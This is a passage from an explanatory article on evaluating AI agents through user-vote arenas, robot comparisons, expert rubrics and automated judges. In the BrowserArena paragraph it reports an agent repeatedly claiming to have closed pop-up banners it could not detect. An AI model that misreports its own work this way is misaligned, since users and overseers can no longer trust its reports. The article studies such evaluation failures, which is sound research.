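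People also disagree most about ties. Anupam and colleagues showed 25 of their users' comparisons to new judges, who spent an average of 57 seconds on each. Pairs of judges gave the same answer 57.6% of the time, or 83% when the researchers left out ties. The new judges' majority matched the original user's vote on 63.2% of tasks, and on all of them once the researchers removed ties and forced a choice between the agents. People mostly agreed on which agent was better, but not on how small a difference should count as a tie.

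This result also suggests that strangers can judge simple web tasks nearly as well as the users who set them. However, the sample is small, and the users invented their tasks for a paid study, so they may have had few unstated preferences that a stranger would miss. Someone who uploads their own sales data is more likely to know things that an outsider doesn't.

Kovuru and Jannu's rules lose some of this advantage. CoArena drops the vote of the user who set the task if anyone else has judged the comparison. Independent votes stop a few active users from dominating the ranking, but the remaining judges have to guess what the user wanted. It would be better to store both kinds of vote and check whether they rank the agents differently.

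Rankings also need many votes. On the chess-style rating scale, Kovuru and Jannu show that the 95% margin of error for the gap between two agents that play only each other is at least

margin = 681 / √n

where *n* is the number of comparisons. After 100 comparisons the margin is 68 points, so an agent that wins 59 of them may be no better than its opponent. After 1,000 the margin is about 22 points.

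### What users reward

DSArena shows what people choose when they bring their own data. Its agents ran for 12 minutes on average, and their PDF reports averaged 13 pages. Users gave reasons for 1,751 votes, citing completeness in 61% of them, accuracy in 48%, charts in 32% and speed in only 11%.

Sun and colleagues also measured which features of a run predicted the votes. The first column of figures below shows how often the analysis with more of a feature won. The second shows the odds ratio, which is the factor by which the odds of winning change when an analysis has one standard deviation more of that feature, with the models and other measured features held constant.

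| Feature | Won when it had more | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Figures | 57.2% | 1.68 (1.36 to 2.14) |
| Running time | 69.3% | 1.59 (1.29 to 1.99) |
| Tables | 68.7% | 1.58 (1.34 to 1.91) |
| Files | 67.2% | 1.24 (1.01 to 1.57) |
| Words | 68.3% | 0.81 (0.52 to 1.26) |

If two analyses would otherwise have an even chance, an odds ratio of 1.68 gives the one with more figures a 63% chance of winning. Longer reports usually won, but the last row suggests that their length wasn't the reason. They also tended to come with more tables, more figures and longer runs.

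The numbers don't prove that adding charts wins votes, because an agent that explores the data more thoroughly may produce both more charts and better conclusions. A platform could test the effect of charts by removing a few at random from some reports before showing them.

The votes suggesting a preference for long runs also come only from comparisons that users completed, so they underrepresent people who minded waiting. Some users stopped a slow agent after the other agent had finished, and 80.6% of those stops came within ten minutes.

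The Code Arena dataset covers websites instead of reports. Chi and colleagues tested their automated judges on 6,858 pairs from it, all from July 2026. They required one to ten minutes of use before a vote and removed ties, sites that failed to build and pairs with nearly identical code. The median time before voting was 188 seconds.

These filters remove many careless votes, but they also remove some informative ones. A user who opens a game that doesn't start may need only ten seconds to reject it. The dataset is therefore better for studying preferences between two working sites than for measuring how often agents produce a broken one. It also excludes users in the European Union, the United Kingdom and four other European countries, so it can't show whether tastes there differ.

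### Objections to live arenas

Arena users choose to take part and choose their own tasks. Kovuru and Jannu concede that their method does not correct for this, and that a ranking may not apply to a different mix of work. A builder can reduce the problem by using only the votes on tasks like their own, though this leaves fewer votes and wider margins of error. A firm could also run a small private arena, where the voters would still be a selected group but would be the staff who will use the agent.

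Critics can also argue that votes reward surface appeal, and DSArena offers some support for this. In a sample of 500 comparisons, when one report had more figures than the other, users picked it 69.7% of the time, while three automated judges picked it 56.7% of the time on average. But in the full data, the report with more figures won only 57.2% of the time. If the sample was random, the difference between 69.7% and 57.2% is too large to be chance, so the size of the gap between people and models is doubtful. Sun and colleagues reply that charts help people to find and compare the main results, so preferring them isn't necessarily superficial. That is a fair defence of preferring clear charts, unless the calculations behind them are wrong.

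The most serious objection is that nobody checks whether the winning result is correct. In BrowserArena, an agent based on DeepSeek-R1 received the highest rating, although it was the only one of the five that couldn't see screenshots. In a separate test, it repeatedly told users that it had closed pop-up banners that it had no way of detecting. The ranking comes from 109 votes and the models date from early 2025, so it is weak evidence about current agents. Together, though, the two results show that an agent can rank first in an arena and still give false reports of its work.

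One reply is that an arena measures what people want, and a separate test can measure correctness. A builder could have automated judges check a sample of winning results for errors, but the judges shouldn't replace the users. On DSArena, each of the three automated judges agreed with the user on about two-thirds of comparisons. Rankings based on the judges' votes correlated with the users' ranking at only 0.46 to 0.64, where 1 would mean the same order. Sampling noise probably accounts for some of the difference, since 500 comparisons among 12 models give each model only about 83 appearances. Each comparison also had just one human vote, so we don't know how often a second user would have agreed with the first.

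### Arenas with real robots

Robots are harder to compare because somebody has to set up the scene twice. In RoboArena, an evaluator at one of seven universities arranges objects, invents a task and runs two unnamed agents from closely matched starting positions. The evaluator then gives each a progress score from 0 to 100, chooses the better one and explains why. Each evaluator can use a different scene, because only the two runs in a pair have to match.

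Atreya and colleagues collected 612 such comparisons of seven agents. To check the resulting ranking, evaluators also ran the other five agents on every task, which made 4,284 runs in total. Ranking the agents by their average progress scores across these runs gave a reference. The pairwise ranking matched this reference better than the ranking from a conventional test in which each agent made 44 attempts at 17 fixed tasks. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good match.

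This result is encouraging, but the check favoured RoboArena because the reference ranking came from the same tasks and evaluators as the pairwise votes, while the conventional test used other tasks. The result is good evidence that a small fixed set of tasks can mislead, but weaker evidence that RoboArena predicts how well robots would do in homes or factories.

Because every comparison can involve a different task, the researchers extended the Bradley-Terry model to allow for difficulty. They assume that tasks fall into a few hidden types, and estimate these from the votes alone. Within one type, the chance that A beats B is

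P(A beats B) = s(a − d) × (1 − s(b − d))

Here *a* and *b* are the agents' abilities on that type of task, *d* is its difficulty, and s(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). The formula can be read as the chance that A succeeds at the task and B fails. If *a* is 1, *b* is 0 and *d* is 0, A wins about 37% of the time and B 13%. If *d* is 5, A wins under 2% of the time and B under 1%, because both nearly always fail. The full model averages over the task types, weighted by how common each is. Its ranking matched the reference ranking more closely than the plain Bradley-Terry model's did.

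Evaluators regularly preferred one of two robots they had given the same progress score, for example because it moved faster or more confidently, so scores alone would have missed some differences. However, freely chosen tasks make it hard to isolate a cause, such as a change in camera angle.

A newer project, *RoboColosseum* (2026), has over 100 robots in five countries and employs full-time evaluators, so it depends less on volunteers. But a professional evaluator who asks a robot to fold a towel has less reason to care about the result than someone who needs the towel folded.

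### Expert scoring of finished work

Another way to keep tasks realistic is to have experts write down what good work looks like and models apply their criteria. For *LH-Bench* (Gupta and Chandwani, 2026), experienced engineers wrote guides for scoring how well agents turned professional designs into working web pages. Each guide refers to events that a judge can find in the trace, such as the agent saving the design's colours and fonts in a file before it started building.

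Three automated judges scored the same 92 runs with two sets of guides. Their average kappa was 0.46 with guides written by a language model and 0.60 with the experts' guides. The experts' set had four guides instead of eight, so expertise may not explain the whole gain.

The models agreed with one another but much less with a domain expert, who made 135 comparisons of the finished pages without knowing which agent had built them. On individual runs, the kappa between the expert's judgements and the automated scores was just 0.08 for the finished page and 0.06 for the process, barely better than chance. The expert and the automated scores both placed the same two agents above the third, but with only three agents, two random rankings would put the same one last a third of the time.

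The expert also rated only 60% of the winning pages as good enough to pass.

In a second set of tasks, agents made teaching videos and presentations. Experts and an automated judge agreed on the best of the three agents, but the experts rated the other two equally, while the judge rated one higher. Gupta and Chandwani suspect the judge gave too much weight to polish, which can also mislead people.

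### Checking automated judges on realistic work

AgentHorizon tests whether automated judges detect a small departure from the instruction in a long run. Annotators wrote pairs of similar instructions and recorded themselves carrying out each one. Swapping the recordings within a pair produces failures that look like finished work. In one example, the instruction asks for a triangle in a logo, but the person draws a pentagon, then recolours and exports it as requested. Without the instructions, one model rated 98.9% of both the matched and the swapped recordings successful.

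The benchmark has 1,373 pairs of instructions and recordings, with a median of 121 steps. GPT-5.5 with tools for searching the recording was the best judge on the 528 hardest pairs, with a balanced accuracy of 80.9%. It correctly identified 90% of failures but only 72% of successes. Claude Opus 4.7 made the two kinds of error about equally often and reached 76%. On the easier cases, the two models scored 92.6% and 94.6%.

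These errors would distort an evaluation. If an agent succeeded on 60% of tasks like the hardest ones, GPT-5.5 would approve only about 47% of its runs. This strictness might be an advantage for training because GPT-5.5 approves few failed runs, but it would also discard many successful ones.

GPT-5.5 scored 68.6% when it received the whole recording at once, 12 points less than with tools, but Qwen 3.6 27B did 7 points better without tools. All the judges had trouble recognising harmful side effects, such as the message to all staff. Lù and colleagues chose cases that three other models often got wrong, so the 80.9% probably understates accuracy on ordinary runs. The recordings also lack common agent failures such as crashes and endless loops, and the models tested are no longer the newest.

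*Interaction-as-a-Judge*, which lets a model try out the software before judging it, shows the opposite imbalance. On the test of game features, its best judge correctly identified 92.1% of working features but only 71.1% of broken ones. (The 81.6% reported earlier is the average of these two figures, so a judge that always answered "broken" would score 50%.) A model that only read the code caught 63% of the broken features. A builder could therefore use the interactive judge to find many faults cheaply, but would still need to check the features it passes.

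### A worked choice for a purchasing agent

Suppose a firm wants an agent to cancel duplicate orders, and its builder has five versions to compare. The figures here are invented.

For training, the builder uses a practice shop with 40 orders. Each task includes one true duplicate and one order that only looks like a duplicate until the agent reads an e-mail. Judges see the e-mail, the order the agent cancelled and the one it kept. Non-experts can compare two runs in about a minute, so 1,000 comparisons take about 17 hours. The practice task lacks the length, stakes and software of the firm's real work, but it keeps the important decision, which is whether an order is really a duplicate.

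For the audit, the builder copies the firm's real purchasing system, with its 4,000 orders and old e-mails, and gives all five versions of the agent the same 60 tasks. The copy differs from the real system only in that mistakes have no real consequences. Purchasing clerks decide whether each run succeeded. At 15 minutes per run, the 300 runs take 75 hours. The builder also plants a few faults to find out how often the clerks miss one, and keeps the audit runs out of the training data.

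| Version | Practice comparisons won | Audit tasks done correctly |
|---|---|---|
| A | 71% | 31 of 60 |
| B | 64% | 36 of 60 |
| C | 52% | 30 of 60 |
| D | 38% | 21 of 60 |
| E | 25% | 12 of 60 |

The two tests rank one of the ten possible pairs, A and B, differently. To see how much this matters, the builder can use mean maximum rank violation, a measure that Atreya and colleagues also used. For each version, the builder finds every other version that the practice test ranks on the wrong side of it, takes the largest gap in audit success, and then averages these gaps across all versions. The gap is 8.3 percentage points for both A and B and zero for the other three, so the average is 3.3 points. If the builder chose A because of the practice test, audit success would be 8.3 points lower than with B.

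The gap may also be due to chance. Suppose A and B had different results on 15 of the 60 tasks, and B succeeded on 10 of those and A on 5. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about 30% of the time. A sensible next step is to run more audit tasks with just these two versions. The builder can also repeatedly split the 60 tasks into random halves and rank all five versions on each half. If the two halves often rank A and B differently, the audit is too small to show that the practice test is wrong.

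A good match among these five versions doesn't guarantee a match after more training. Very weak versions like E also make the two tests look more alike than they are, because any test would rank them last. The builder should repeat the audit with versions that are close in quality, including one from late in training. If the agent's practice results keep improving while its audit results stay the same, it is learning something that only works in the practice shop. The clerks' notes on the failed audit runs should then show what to add to the practice tasks, such as duplicates listed under different supplier codes.
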